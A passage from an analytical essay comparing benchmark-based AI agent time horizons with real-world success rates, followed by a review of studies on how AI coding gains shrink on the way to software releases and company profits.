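As with fields that lag behind software, the gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the delay would be about 18 months, or six months if experts' greater speed explains a factor of ten of the gap.

If real horizons doubled only every 19 months, the gap would exceed 200-fold within a year, and no fixed delay could correct the forecast.

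Naam argues that the gap is widening. In September, he put the ECI-based estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 4 hours and OpenAI's actual 80% horizon at about 15 minutes, a factor of 16. In November the factor was 33, because the estimate had more than doubled while the actual horizon had barely changed. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the comparison is less certain. But Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests can't explain the increase, because it lengthens the real tasks and so narrows the gap.

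OpenAI's success rates suggest that the answer depends on the standard of success. Drawing a curve like METR's through the two rates for each month converts them into time horizons. The table treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and those of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | about 4 months |
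| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | about 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 19 months |

The length of real tasks that agents could complete with 35% success grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark horizon. At 50% success, it slowly fell behind the benchmark, and at 80% it hardly grew at all. The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones, so their success rate declined less steeply as tasks got longer.

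The bottom row is the least certain, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those OpenAI's two rates cover. As a rough check, the March curve implies 87% success on tasks of seven and a half minutes, close to the 86% Naam gives for tasks under 15 minutes. The October value of 16 minutes matches his adjusted figure only by chance, since this calculation doesn't adjust for ambiguous requests. If 14% of requests were impossible, the October length would be 32 minutes, still far below 9 hours.

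So Naam's evidence is a good reason to reject forecasts that simply extend the benchmark trend to predict highly reliable, unsupervised research. It is weaker evidence that models have stopped becoming more useful for real work. Researchers who can easily check a result benefit when the success rate on long tasks rises from 13% to 35%, even if the 80% horizon stays at 15 minutes.

The pace of future improvement matters more than the current gap. The next table starts from a task length of 16 minutes in October 2026 and shows when agents would complete, with 80% success, tasks that take an eight-hour working day.

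| Doubling time of the real 80% horizon | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | spring 2028 |
| 5 months | late 2028 |
| 19 months | mid-2034 |

A company could find out which pace is right by saving a sample of its researchers' requests and giving the same ones to each new model, so that changes in the choice of tasks don't affect the comparison. If the remaining failures come mostly from vague requests and faulty tools, the 80% horizon could also rise quickly once companies fix those problems, but if they come from poor judgement, it will rise only as fast as judgement improves.

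### From finished tasks to finished products

Outside the AI companies, the evidence covers more of the path from a single task to a product that people use.

METR's experiments with open-source developers measured whether AI saved time on single tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The second experiment, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, found uncertain time savings of 4% to 18%.

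Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A few such tasks can save more time than all the others combined. Suppose a developer's week contains 30 hours of ordinary tasks, which AI shortens by 4%, and 10 hours of tasks that AI cuts to one hour. The 40 hours of work then take 29.8 hours, which is 1.34 times as fast. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the experiment finds a saving of 4%. But some participants also chose different tasks because they had AI, and time saved on a task they would otherwise have skipped may be worth little.

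A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. This effect is much larger than the one METR measured, but the two studies measured different things. A pull request can contain one line or a thousand, and other people still have to review it. The result is good evidence that developers propose more changes, but weaker evidence that users get twice as much useful software.

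According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the gains from AI shrank at each stage between writing code and people using the software. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

The bottleneck formula would produce the same loss if coding were about 36% of the work behind a release. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would cut the total time to 64% + 13% = 77% of the original, which gives 1.3 times as many releases. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 56% unless design, testing and review also sped up. With the same 36% share, if coding speed rose by as much as pull requests did in He and colleagues' study, releases would rise by about 23%.

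Coding activity may also rise without coding becoming faster in this sense. Developers may write code that never goes into a product, or they may put more changes into each release, in which case a count of releases understates the benefit. Larger releases don't explain the missing downloads as easily, but people have limited time for new software, so better or more plentiful programs may compete for the same users.

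Gains in company profits come later still. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on profit before interest and taxes stayed at 37%.

That figure counts firms and doesn't measure the size of the effect. A company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 10% would be in the 37% both times. Competition can also force firms to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, so AI could change an industry without raising its profits. But if agents were already transforming most large firms, more firms would probably report at least some effect. The survey results fit an early stage of automation, when AI does a growing share of tasks but people still do most of the work that limits output. The results would look much the same if the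 remaining work proved too hard to automate.
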